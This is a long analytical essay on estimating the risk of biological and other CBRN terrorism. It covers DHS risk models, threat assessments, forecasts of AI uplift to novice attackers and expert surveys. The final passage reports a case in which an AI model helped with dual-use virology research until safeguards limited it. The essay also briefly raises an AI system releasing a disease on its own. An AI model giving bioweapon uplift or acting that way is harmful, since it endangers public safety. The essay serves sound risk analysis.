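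A risk assessment can overstate the benefit of a defense if it assumes that attackers won't adapt to it. Suppose that experts estimate an 80% chance that attackers will choose disease A, which would kill 1,000 people, and a 20% chance that they will choose disease B, which would kill 900. The expected toll is 980 deaths. The government then buys a vaccine that cuts the toll from disease A to 100. If the assessment keeps the same probabilities, the expected toll falls to 260, an apparent reduction of almost three-quarters. But attackers who know about the vaccine will choose disease B and kill 900 people, so the real reduction is only about 8%.

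The committee suggested three kinds of model in which the attackers choose what to do. The first treats the attack as a decision problem from the terrorists' point of view. In the second, the government invests in defences, the attackers see these and pick the most damaging option left, and the government then responds with what it has. The third uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what an opponent does, and treats the consequences of each choice as random.

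The model also had more basic faults. The department had scaled its results to add up to 1 and did not publish the number it divided them by. Three diseases with 60, 30 and 10 expected deaths would therefore get the same scores (0.6, 0.3 and 0.1) as three with 60,000, 30,000 and 10,000. The results still ranked the diseases, but nobody could tell from them whether bioterrorism was a small problem or an enormous one. The calculation of repeated attacks contained mathematical errors, and the committee thought it pointless in any case because a first attack would change everyone's behaviour and make the old probabilities useless. The data needed to calculate how diseases spread did not exist for many of the 28 agents. The committee unanimously advised the government not to base decisions on the model until the department had fixed it.

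DHS and some risk analysts disputed some of this. They reasonably argued that defenders are uncertain about what attackers will do, and that probabilities are the normal way to express uncertainty. Models of calculating attackers can also be unrealistic, because they assume that terrorists know the defences and pick the most damaging option, whereas Aum Shinrikyo's leader switched projects on impulse. But to decide which defences to buy, a government still needs a model in which attackers' choices can change when the defences do.

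### What came after the critique

DHS largely kept the old approach. A second National Research Council committee called the department's response "incremental" and said that much deeper change was necessary (*Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis*, 2010). It found that DHS had apparently used the same general method for its 2008 and 2010 biological assessments, and had extended it to chemical weapons and to all CBRN weapons together.

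The second committee also looked at the department's other models. The models for floods, earthquakes and hurricanes were close to the state of the art, because engineers could check them against hundreds of real disasters. The committee found no terrorism model good enough to support decisions. It also advised against combining terrorism and natural disasters into one score, which it thought would probably mislead people. It wanted officials to present the risks side by side, each with its own measures and uncertainty.

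The models had a modest effect on policy. DHS spent at least $70 million on more than 20 CBRN risk assessments between 2004 and early 2012, according to *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012) by GAO, the US Congress's auditor. GAO examined 12 plans for responding to CBRN attacks and found that the assessments had directly informed only two.

Outsiders cannot check the results. A working draft of the *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015), which compares many dangers facing the United States, takes its estimates for CBRN terrorism from the department's 2011 model. The likelihoods and any comparison of the overall risk with other dangers are secret, though some estimates of the harm are public.

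In 2016 the department asked RAND to design a new comparison of natural and man-made threats (RAND 2018). No public evidence shows that the department has replaced the event trees for bioterrorism with a model in which attackers adapt.

### The American assessment of March 2026

The U.S. Intelligence Community's Annual Threat Assessment describes threats in words rather than using a model of this kind. The March 2026 edition forecasts that the next terrorist attacker in the United States will probably be a lone offender based in the country. This forecast partly reflects changes in al-Qaeda and Islamic State. Both still want to attack the United States, and together they have roughly 27,000 to 46,000 members, mostly fighting in local wars. But American and allied operations have made it harder for them to train and send attackers, so they try to recruit people online who already live in the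 United States. Teenagers were behind a significant share of Islamist extremist plots in the country in 2025.

The chapter on weapons of mass destruction is almost entirely about states. According to the assessment, China, North Korea and Russia "probably maintain the knowledge and capability" to make and use traditional biological agents and toxins. "Probably" means 55–80% on the official scale, but it is unclear whether this applies to each country or to all three together. If each country independently had a 70% chance of having the capability, the chance that all three had it would be 34%. The assessment is more definite that all three have worked on highly infectious or contagious diseases and that North Korea still does.

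According to the assessment, most states with chemical or biological programmes have developed these weapons for limited purposes, such as assassinations and special operations. Russia's intelligence services have used Novichok nerve agents in two assassination attempts since 2018, and its army has used chemicals in thousands of attacks on Ukrainian troops since 2022. Some states have also kept or expanded their ability to use such weapons on a large scale. Analysts say this is partly because these governments believe the United States and its allies have similar weapons. If so, a false belief about an enemy can keep a programme going even if nobody plans to attack.

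The chapters on AI and on weapons of mass destruction mention that AI could help design weapons and that advances in biotechnology could lead to new biological threats, but give no probability for either. They do not discuss terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

### MI5 on AI and biological weapons

Seven months later, McCallum gave that possibility much more prominence. He listed ways people were already misusing AI, including propaganda and cyberattacks. He then said that, among misuses of AI, he gave the most weight to its potential to change the danger from existing or new biological weapons, although this was "not yet realised".

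LBC reports that, in answer to questions, he said AI could give dangerous knowledge to people with little skill if the companies' safeguards failed, or could create new diseases. The first risk would increase the number of people capable of an attack, while the second could make an attack worse even if that number stayed the same.

McCallum might give such an attack "weight" because he thinks it quite likely, or because he thinks it very unlikely but so terrible that it still deserves the most attention. His speech is therefore evidence about MI5's priorities, not an estimate of the risk. It is also a change from the previous year, when, according to the BBC's *MI5 operating in new era of terror and state threats, says chief*, he said only that it would be reckless to ignore AI's potential to cause harm. He did not say whether secret evidence, new experiments or more capable AI models had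 persuaded him.

McCallum also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5, which works with the National Crime Agency and the government's cyber security centre. Its job is to use every available source to "separate the bluster from the realities", according to CNA. He also wants MI5 to take seriously the danger from AI systems themselves, since people have no experience with something that can out-think them.

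Most of the speech was about more familiar threats. MI5's caseload on hostile states has quadrupled in ten years, with Russia the leading aggressor, and the police made more than 50 arrests over Iran-linked operations in the past year. The caseload would also grow if MI5 moved staff from terrorism to hostile states, even if the threat stayed the same.

### States and small groups compared

States have done far more harm with these weapons than anyone else:

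| | Non-state actors | States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical attack on civilians | 14 deaths (Tokyo, 1995) | 3,200 to 5,000 deaths (Halabja, Iraq, 1988) |
| Biological attack | 5 deaths (United States, 2001) | An estimated 30,000 deaths (Japanese attack in China) |
| Nuclear attack | None | About 140,000 deaths (Hiroshima, 1945) |
| Accident in a biological weapons programme | No known deaths | At least 66 deaths (Sverdlovsk, 1979) |

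Much of the gap between states and small groups comes from states having more staff, money and time. A state's specialists can also fail repeatedly, and they don't have to hide their weapons tests from the police as a small group does.

Governments have more reason for restraint than apocalyptic sects because they can lose territory, armies and populations, which the sects do not have. The U.S. Intelligence Community expects Russia to keep observing the long-standing norm against large-scale use of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons unless the war in Ukraine changes significantly. This is somewhat reassuring, but Russia's restraint depends on how badly its government thinks the war is going.

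Deterrence requires a victim to know whom to punish. A missile's origin is obvious, but a disease may spread for days or weeks before anyone realises there has been an attack, and it may look natural. American analysts say that some states are developing chemical and biological weapons that are harder to detect, treat or trace. Such weapons would weaken deterrence most for small, deniable attacks. Britain's two best-known CBRN attacks fit this pattern: the poisoning of the former Russian agent Alexander Litvinenko with radioactive polonium in 2006 and the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018. The Cabinet Office's *Smaller scale CBRN attacks* treats both as smaller-scale incidents, and each killed one person. British investigators blamed Russia for both, so even small attacks can come from states.

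States and small groups also overlap. McCallum said that Russia pays criminals to carry out attacks and exploits naive volunteers. A government is unlikely to trust such people with its most dangerous weapons, since it could not control how they used them. But using such people makes it harder to classify an attack as the work of a state or of a small group.

Deterrence does nothing to prevent accidents. Accidents are mainly a danger in large programmes, which handle more dangerous material, and for longer, than any small group could.

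### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had the largest biological weapons programme in history, and Aum Shinrikyo's was tiny by comparison. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, in 1972 and then secretly expanded its work. At its peak the programme employed tens of thousands of people, many at institutes that pretended to do civilian research. They worked on anthrax and on contagious diseases, including plague and smallpox.

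In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found this plausible. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

Western intelligence agencies suspected that the Soviet biological weapons programme existed but badly underestimated it. They learned how large it was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. It had tens of thousands of staff, yet had stayed largely hidden for over fifteen years from some of the best-funded intelligence agencies in the world. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no means of checking whether its members comply, as the National Academies note. These are reasons to treat the word "probably" in assessments of today's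 programmes as a sign of real uncertainty, and to doubt that anyone outside those programmes knows their size.

As far as historians have been able to establish, the Soviet Union never used these weapons in a major attack. Its restraint over a few decades shows that a state can have an enormous capability without using it, but is weak evidence that every government will do the same. By contrast, a small group that overcame all the obstacles would probably have done so in order to attack.

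When the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its weapons scientists lost their income, and Western governments paid some of them to do peaceful research so that they would not sell their skills. No public evidence shows that a terrorist group obtained a working biological weapon from them. But state programmes can add to the danger from small groups by training people who, like these scientists, may later need money, or who come to hold a grudge.

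### Why official assessments can mislead

The annual American assessment mainly covers the year ahead, which favours harms that happen every year over small yearly risks that add up over decades. The 2026 edition begins with organised crime and drugs, and synthetic opioids killed more than 38,000 Americans in the year to September 2025. An attack that had a 1% chance of happening each year and would kill a million Americans would cause no deaths in 99 years out of 100, but its expected toll would be 10,000 deaths a year, about a quarter of the toll from synthetic opioids.

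Secrecy protects informants, but it also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Intelligence agencies seriously underestimated the Soviet biological programme. American agencies made the opposite error in 2002, when they said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Inspectors who searched the country after the invasion found no stockpiles. Both errors occurred because analysts who lack direct evidence rely heavily on what they already believe about a government.

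Politics can affect what an assessment emphasises. The stated aim of the 2026 American edition is to provide independent and unvarnished intelligence, but its foreword credits President Trump with "sealing" the Mexican border. Its chapter on terrorism deals almost entirely with Islamists. Byman and colleagues, at a research institute in Washington, instead describe attackers in the United States whose ideologies are often niche or blended and fit the usual categories poorly. The two may differ partly because American intelligence agencies mostly look abroad. The order and length of the chapters are weak evidence of how large each threat is, though the political language does not make the findings false.

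Officials also have good reason to warn too often. If an attack happens without a warning, investigators will ask who missed it, but few people remember a warning about something that never happened. If missing an attack is 50 times as bad for an official as raising a false alarm, it makes sense to warn whenever the chance of an attack is above about 2%, and about 98% of warnings issued at that threshold would be false alarms. This may also be the right policy for the public, since a missed attack can kill thousands of people, but it means that a warning doesn't necessarily indicate that an attack is likely.

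The National Research Council's expert committee, which strongly criticized the department's model in 2008, showed the same tendency. It wrote that bioengineering was now available to small terrorist groups "and even to deranged individuals", and that a pandemic started by terrorists could cause millions of casualties. Seventeen years later, very few of the novices in the Active Site trial completed its core laboratory tasks.

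## Forecasts and expert surveys of human-made catastrophe

Intelligence agencies mostly describe threats in words and keep many of their numerical estimates secret. Outside researchers publish theirs, so anyone can check the forecasts once the period they cover has ended.

### Two forecasts that have come due

In 2005, specialists surveyed by the American senator Richard Lugar put the chance of a CBRN attack over the next five years at 50% (Righetti, 2025, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*). No terrorist set off a nuclear or radiological device in that time, but al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq carried out its chlorine bombings. Whether a CBRN attack occurred depends on whether those bombings count. Either answer would be weak evidence of the specialists' skill, because a forecast of 50% is equally far from yes and no.

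Rees's bet with Pinker had more precise terms. In 2017 they staked $400 on whether "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. The period had ended by 2021, but UnHerd reported that the bet was still unsettled. Covid-19 caused enough casualties, with more than a million reported deaths in the second half of 2020 alone. But Rees wins only if the pandemic began with a human error such as a laboratory accident, and scientists still disagree about that. The writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both men, would have taken Pinker's side in 2017 but now thinks Rees has won.

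If the virus came from an animal market, Pinker wins the $400, even though a disaster as large as Rees feared happened. If it came from a laboratory, Rees wins because of an accident, which would not be evidence that terrorists can do the same.

### A model of lone attackers

Luca Righetti, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, divides the risk into six numbers so that readers who disagree can see which one to change. He considers only individuals and groups of up to five people who deliberately try to start an epidemic by making a known virus. He defines an epidemic as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. He leaves out states, larger organisations such as Aum Shinrikyo, and weapons that do not spread from person to person, such as anthrax.

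His rounded estimates for the present, without further help from AI, are these:

| | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Share of those whom nothing else would stop | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Chance that each tries in a given year | 0.3 in a million | 0.03 in a million | 0.01 in a million |
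| Expected releases a year | 0.0060 | 0.0020 | 0.0007 |

(The summary table in Righetti's paper labels the third row as the share who would be caught or stopped, but the body of the paper defines it as the share who succeed. By coincidence, the total is almost the same either way.)

The last row is the product of the four above it. Its entries add up to 0.0087 releases a year, or about one every 115 years. Righetti estimates a 20% chance that a release starts an epidemic, which makes the yearly risk of an epidemic about 0.17%. His published figure is 0.15% because he ran the calculation 100,000 times with varying inputs and reported the median.

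The sixth number is the average death toll of such an epidemic, 2.5 million. Multiplying by 0.17% gives about 4,300 expected deaths a year, but Righetti's published figure is 2,000, which is again the median. The median is well below the average here because a few of the simulated futures have enormous death tolls. His 90% range is 146 to 35,000 deaths a year, and if the results follow a log-normal curve, the average is 8,000 or 9,000. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention should use the average.

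In Righetti's rounded figures, people with biology PhDs make up 13% of those capable of an attack but about 70% of the risk, because each is at least ten times as likely as the others to attempt one. Righetti assumes this higher rate partly because people who expect to succeed have more reason to try, and partly because the suspected sender of the 2001 anthrax letters had a PhD in microbiology.

### Where the model's numbers come from

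Righetti had good data for two of the six numbers. Official statistics show how many people earn science degrees, and historians have recorded how many people past epidemics killed. He relied largely on specialists to estimate laboratory success, and they disagreed. Some told him that even a biologist with a PhD would struggle to make a virus outside their own speciality, while others said that most novices could do it with online resources and courses.

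Success also depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti estimates that about a third of those who put in a month of work would still be trying after three months, and one in twelve after a year. He drew on past terrorist plots and a survey, and checked the result against studies of diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions. If most would-be attackers give up within months, an AI model would add little to the risk unless it made the work fast enough for the less persistent to finish before they lost interest.

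The least well-supported estimate is the number of people who would try to start an epidemic. Past attempts to get CBRN weapons suggest about 0.01 attempts a year per million science graduates. Known plots against American presidents amount to about 0.1 per million Americans. Righetti thinks that wanting to cause an epidemic is much rarer, but also that records miss many attempts. Some of the experts he surveyed gave rates as high as 100 per million for people with biology PhDs, but he suspects they misunderstood the question. He chose 0.03 per million for graduates, which is close to the 0.025 per million that results from spreading Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual" over 40 years. Neither figure comes from a count of people who want to start an epidemic, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

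### What AI help would change

Righetti then supposes that an AI model passes two tests. In a trial, it enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months. It also helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of government-appointed judges rates as satisfactory. He assumes that biologists with PhDs would become twice as likely to succeed, and that twice as many people in the other groups would try once they knew the work had become easier.

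In his simulations, the number of capable people rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, to about 1.0%, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that are less likely to try. Expected deaths rise to 14,000 a year. Based on the rounded figures, graduates' share of the risk rises from under a quarter to more than 60%. If AI could also identify more dangerous viruses, the yearly chance would rise slightly more, to 1.3%, but expected deaths would reach 52,000 a year because each epidemic would be worse.

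No published trial has shown AI reaching the first of these thresholds. In the Active Site trial, the gain from AI was between about minus 10 and plus 7 percentage points. This suggests that models from mid-2025 fell short of the threshold, although the trial's tasks and participants differed from those the threshold describes. The 1.0% forecast therefore applies to a world with better models than those and no new safeguards.

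In Righetti's estimate, the effects of ability and willingness multiply. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if he raises only the graduates' laboratory success rate, to 10%, and below 33,000 if he raises only their willingness, to one in a million. If he raises both, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year. A laboratory trial can measure the change in ability, but no ethical experiment could measure the change in willingness.

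Righetti paid six specialists and five superforecasters to review the model and enter their own estimates. The group included Vogel, who has long criticised exaggerated claims about bioterrorism, and Ackerman, who wrote *Existential Terrorism* with Kallenborn. The group's medians were 0.1% a year without AI help and 0.6% with it, a little lower than Righetti's. The reviewers had read a draft with his reasoning before they answered, which probably pulled their estimates towards his. Some reviewers' 90% ranges for the same quantity did not overlap.

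### The survey of 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. Righetti's range for deaths implies that about 95% of the epidemics in his model would be that large, so the lone attackers he modeled would account for roughly half of the overall risk that the median expert estimated.

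The experts also estimated the risk if AI reached various levels of ability. Their median estimate rose to 1.5% if an AI model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The median participant did not expect AI to reach this level until after 2030, but according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the paper that reports the survey, OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

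Taken literally, this means that the experts should have raised their estimate from 0.3% to 1.5% immediately. There are reasons to doubt that they would have. When they assumed instead that AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, their median was 1.25%, slightly lower than the 1.5% for the test score. A test score matters mainly as a sign of what people could do with the model, so it is hard to see why it should be more alarming than the ability itself. And when the institute surveyed a different mix of people later in 2025, after o3 had passed the mark, their median was again 0.3%. People seem to change their estimates more when they imagine a piece of news than when it arrives.

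In the scenario where half of non-experts could make influenza virus, the experts estimated that the risk would fall from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies made their safeguards hard to bypass and the law required DNA suppliers to check both customers and orders. This estimate applies only if the measures work as intended, and the American screening policy of November 2026 does not yet cover private buyers.

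### A test of the forecasters

The later group had to make a prediction that researchers could soon check. Before the Active Site trial was finished, the institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of novices would complete all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare the median answers with the results:

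| | Internet only | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts came between the other two groups. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the worst predictions, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it was to learn. With only 17 virologists, though, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

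The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many novices would succeed with AI. Their median forecast was 27%, or about 21 people, but only four succeeded. They may still have been right about how much AI helps. Their medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, and the trial was too small to rule that out, since its 95% interval went up to 2.62. The virologists predicted this ratio best. They expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third, which was closer to the result than the doubling that superforecasters predicted.

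Forecasters expected AI to take years longer than it did to beat virologists on a written test, and to help beginners in a laboratory more than it did. Correcting for a general tendency to overestimate or underestimate AI would have made one of these forecasts worse. The forecasters misjudged the connection between answering questions about laboratory work and helping a beginner do it.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents learned the results and reconsidered the risk that people would cause a major outbreak in 2028. (This time, "major" meant at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage.) Nine raised their estimates, 30 kept them and 26 lowered them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

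These changes are tiny compared with the disagreement among the forecasters. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The estimates moved closer together in the second survey, after everyone had seen the results and each other's answers. The evidence may have resolved some of the disagreement, or people may have disliked being far from the group.

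Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how the results of a repeat trial would change their risk estimates. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate would rise to 0.7%. If half succeeded with AI, it would rise to 1.3%. The forecasters expected lower success rates, predicting that 7% of novices would succeed with 2026 models and 11% with 2030 models. They had just overestimated the results of one trial, so they may have overcorrected for the next.

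### Why the surveys are so far above the attack statistics

The power law fitted to past terrorist attacks implies a chance of about 0.006% a year that an attack will kill 100,000 people. The experts' estimate of 0.3% is 50 times as high, but the surveys also count laboratory accidents and releases by states.

A third set of forecasts helps to separate these causes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made predictions, discussed them in teams and tried to persuade each other. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports how many biological attacks with more than 100,000 deaths they expected by 2050. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.038 attacks by non-state actors and 0.15 by states. Spread over 28 years, that is about 0.14% a year for non-state actors and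 0.54% for states.

The figure for non-state actors is almost the same as Righetti's 0.15%, but the two are not fully independent, because he used the institute's later survey and recruited forecasters on its recommendation. Both are more than 20 times the power law's figure, so removing accidents and states closes only a small part of the gap. Most of the gap comes from a belief that engineered diseases will not follow the pattern of bombings and shootings. That belief is reasonable, but the historical record cannot confirm it, because even if the risk were 0.3% every year, there would be an 84% chance of 58 years without such a disaster.

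The tournament's superforecasters also thought a state was about four times as likely as a non-state actor to carry out a biological attack of this size. A survey question about "human-caused" epidemics as a whole does not separate states from non-state actors, so people who cite the results as evidence about terrorism may be overstating the terrorists' share.

The tournament's biological experts gave answers that are hard to reconcile. They expected more attacks with over 1,000 deaths than the superforecasters did (3.4 by 2050, compared with 2), but their median for attacks with over 100,000 deaths was zero. Yet they gave a 3% chance that an engineered disease would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. Williams suggests they may not have connected the two kinds of question, or may have been thinking of other routes, such as an AI system releasing a disease on its own. The group had only 14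 members, eight of them graduate students, and only seven completed the final survey. Clancy treated the tournament's forecasts as the gold standard for biological risk, but called the disagreement between its experts and superforecasters substantial.

### AI, nuclear weapons and engineered disease compared

The tournament also covered AI and nuclear weapons, so its results can be compared with three other sources. The philosopher Toby Ord gave estimates for each danger in his book *The Precipice* (2020). The other two sources are surveys about AI. Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026.

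| Source | What counts | By | AI | Nuclear weapons | Engineered disease |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | A tenth of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | 2.1% | 4% | 0.8% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | The same | 2100 | 12% | 8% | 3% |
| Ord, 2020 | Extinction or permanent collapse | 2120 | 10% | 0.1% | 3.3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | A tenth of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid | – | – |
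| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | Over one million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm to society | 2030 | 21.5% for dangerous capabilities | – | 21.0% for all AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks |

Engineered disease ranks last in both tournament rows. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first, and the experts put AI first. Ord also puts AI first, but he ranks engineered disease far above nuclear war because he uses a different threshold for catastrophe. A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people and still leave survivors who rebuild, while a disease might in theory reach everyone. His ranking is therefore compatible with the superforecasters', even though his figures are much higher.

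The tournament recruited some of its experts from organisations that work on existential risk, so they were probably more worried than other specialists. That may explain why their 2022 estimate of 12% for AI is higher than the estimates experts gave in 2026, even for a world of rapid progress.

### How the bar changes the answer

The last row of the table, which looks the most alarming, gives a chance of about one in five within five years, but for a broad definition of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it crossed any one of several thresholds, and a loss of $100 billion or a global collapse of democracy was enough, even without any deaths. On the same scale, the experts gave a 12.8% chance of catastrophe from false information that AI systems spread by accident, and it is very unlikely that they were thinking mainly of a million deaths.

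The category that includes biological weapons also includes malicious software and autonomous weapons used by armies, so the 21.0% is not an estimate for small groups or disease alone. The "Dangerous capabilities" category overlaps with it because it covers harm from AI's abilities, whether caused by a malicious person, a system pursuing the wrong goal or a simple failure. Comparing the two figures therefore cannot show whether misuse or loss of control is the greater danger.

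The published percentages are also averages, while the other surveys report medians. If nine experts say 1% and one says 90%, the average is about 10% and the median is 1%. Even when the experts assumed that governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions, they gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2030. People asked to divide 100% among five levels of harm may be reluctant to give the worst level much less than 5%. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as a summary of beliefs, not as calibrated frequencies, and warn against adding them up. The survey is better evidence of how experts rank the risks than of how likely each one is. With precautions, the figures for weapons and for dangerous capabilities fell to 12% each, among the largest reductions for any of the risks.

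The 2026 survey asked the same panel about two levels of harm, and the estimates differed greatly. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, and members of the public said 35%. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and less often from people deliberately using AI as a weapon. The median expert gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if AI progressed slowly, and a 5% chance if it progressed rapidly.

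Forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work by 2030. Forecasters who expected a high risk and those who expected a low one agreed that faster progress increases the danger, because society has less time to adapt. Some doubted that the death toll would get that high, because they expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting first.

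The panel also estimated the chance that a tenth of humanity would die from any cause. With rapid progress, the median expert put it at 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for AI alone. AI's share of the total risk, calculated for each expert separately, had a median of about two-thirds in the rapid scenario and 30% in the slow one. Some forecasters argued that AI would be involved in almost any future catastrophe. An epidemic that a terrorist started with a chatbot's help might count under AI, so it is misleading to compare the percentages for AI and biology as if they were separate risks.

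### Three routes to a figure for extinction

Even if a small group or individual caused a global catastrophe, it would be very unlikely to end humanity, and estimates of the risk of extinction are the least certain of all. Millett and Snyder-Beattie used three methods to estimate this risk for biological weapons.

Expert surveys of human-made catastrophe started with an informal one at a 2008 conference in Oxford. The median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100, which is roughly 2 in 10,000 a year. The participants had chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophes, and nobody had tested their skill at forecasting.

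The second method starts with a study's estimate that research on dangerous viruses in the United States has a 0.002% to 0.1% chance each year of accidentally causing a global pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four to cover the whole world, assuming that a quarter of such research takes place in the United States. This gives a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a pandemic each year. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end humanity or permanently wreck civilisation, which gives a yearly risk of between 1.6 and 80 in 100 million. They admit that the one in 10,000 figure is somewhat arbitrary, and the result is directly proportional to it.

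For the third, they extended a power law for chemical and biological terrorism. In their version, the share of attacks that kill at least *x* people is

*x*^−0.5.

The probability that an attack kills five billion people is 0.000014. If there is one attack a year and a 10% chance that so many deaths would lead to extinction, the yearly risk of extinction is 1.4 in a million. A similar calculation for biological weapons in wars gives 0.5 in a million.

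The highest of these results is almost 14,000 times the lowest. Even the power law, which looks the most objective, predicts deadlier attacks than have occurred. It implies that one biological attack in ten kills at least 100 people. At one attack a year, about six attacks between 1968 and 2025 should have killed that many, but the deadliest attack by a non-state actor killed five people. The exponent may be misleading because it comes from casualties, which include the injured. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's example of a very large attack is Aum Shinrikyo's, which injured thousands of people but killed few.

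They say that the true risk could differ from their estimates by many orders of magnitude. They do not find this reassuring, because the true risk cannot be much lower than an estimate close to zero, but it could be far higher. They also argue that their methods, which are all based on the past, leave out the main source of future danger, which is technology that makes biological weapons much easier to build.

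### Thorstad's case against the high estimates

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks this kind of reasoning allows high risk estimates to go unsupported. In *Exaggerating the risks* (2023), he searches Ord's chapter on disease for arguments that would justify a one-in-30 chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics, and finds none that comes close.

Ord describes laboratory accidents, but these concern diseases on the scale of the 1918 influenza, which did not threaten humanity's survival. The thousand-page study of virus research that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used modelled no outbreak with more than 80 million deaths. Ord also describes the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme and its stockpiles of smallpox and plague. Thorstad replies that Ord leaves out how little the programme achieved, and quotes a specialist who concluded that the Soviet Union never got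 a biological weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. Thorstad's point about military usefulness is a good one, but a weapon that is useless to an army because nobody can control it can still be very dangerous to everyone.

Ord argues that as more people learn to use biotechnology, it becomes more likely that one of them will want to kill everyone. He asks what will happen when the people able to start a pandemic include a group like Aum Shinrikyo. Thorstad replies that a question is not an argument, and that Ord has to show that such groups will soon have the means. He also rejects the claim, made by Ord and by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, that Aum wanted to destroy humanity. If he is right, Aum, the best-known example of a well-funded group with that aim, is not a valid example.

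Some of Thorstad's arguments are weaker. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from natural pandemics at one in 10,000 by the end of the century, and Thorstad objects that nobody believes 10,000 repetitions of Covid-19 would include one. Steven Byrnes replied in the comments that the right comparison is 10,000 different pandemics, since Covid-19 kills far fewer than 5% of the people it infects and the worry is about a much deadlier disease. It is less obvious that all of those pandemics would be survivable.

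Thorstad's more general objection is that Ord starts from too high a probability. He argues that a probability can be one in 10 billion as easily as one in 30, so anyone who proposes the larger figure needs a strong argument for it. Ord's defenders can answer that one in 10 billion needs an argument too, and that a history without engineered pandemics cannot provide it. Ord called his figures rough and wrote that each could easily be three times too high or too low. The tournament's biological experts gave about 1% for extinction by 2100, just below that range, and the superforecasters gave 0.01%, far below it.

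The surveys of smaller catastrophes provide another check on Ord's estimate. If the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths is 0.3%, the chance of at least one in a century is about 26%. For the chance of an existential catastrophe to be 3.3%, as Ord estimates, about one in eight centuries with such an epidemic would have to end in extinction or permanent collapse. That seems far too many, since neither the 1918 influenza nor Covid-19 came close to causing either outcome. At 1.5% a year, the experts' figure for a world with more capable AI, the share falls to about one in 24, which is still high. Ord's estimate makes sense only if future engineered diseases are much deadlier than any known pandemic, or if far more people become able to make them than the experts in these surveys expect.

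## Observed misuse and misbehaviour of advanced AI systems

Most direct evidence of how AI systems have misbehaved or been misused comes from AI companies, which can read conversations that governments and outside researchers never see. The companies decide which cases to publish, so their reports are better evidence that something can happen than of how often it does.

### Five cases of suspicious biological research

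Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude, the company's AI model, for research that could also help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic knew of no other private company that had published evidence of this kind.

| Subject of the research | What Claude did | Effect of the safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes that could make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more harmful | Edited later research documents | Blocked the original grant application |
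| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Helped plan studies and analyse data for several weeks | Limited the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models |
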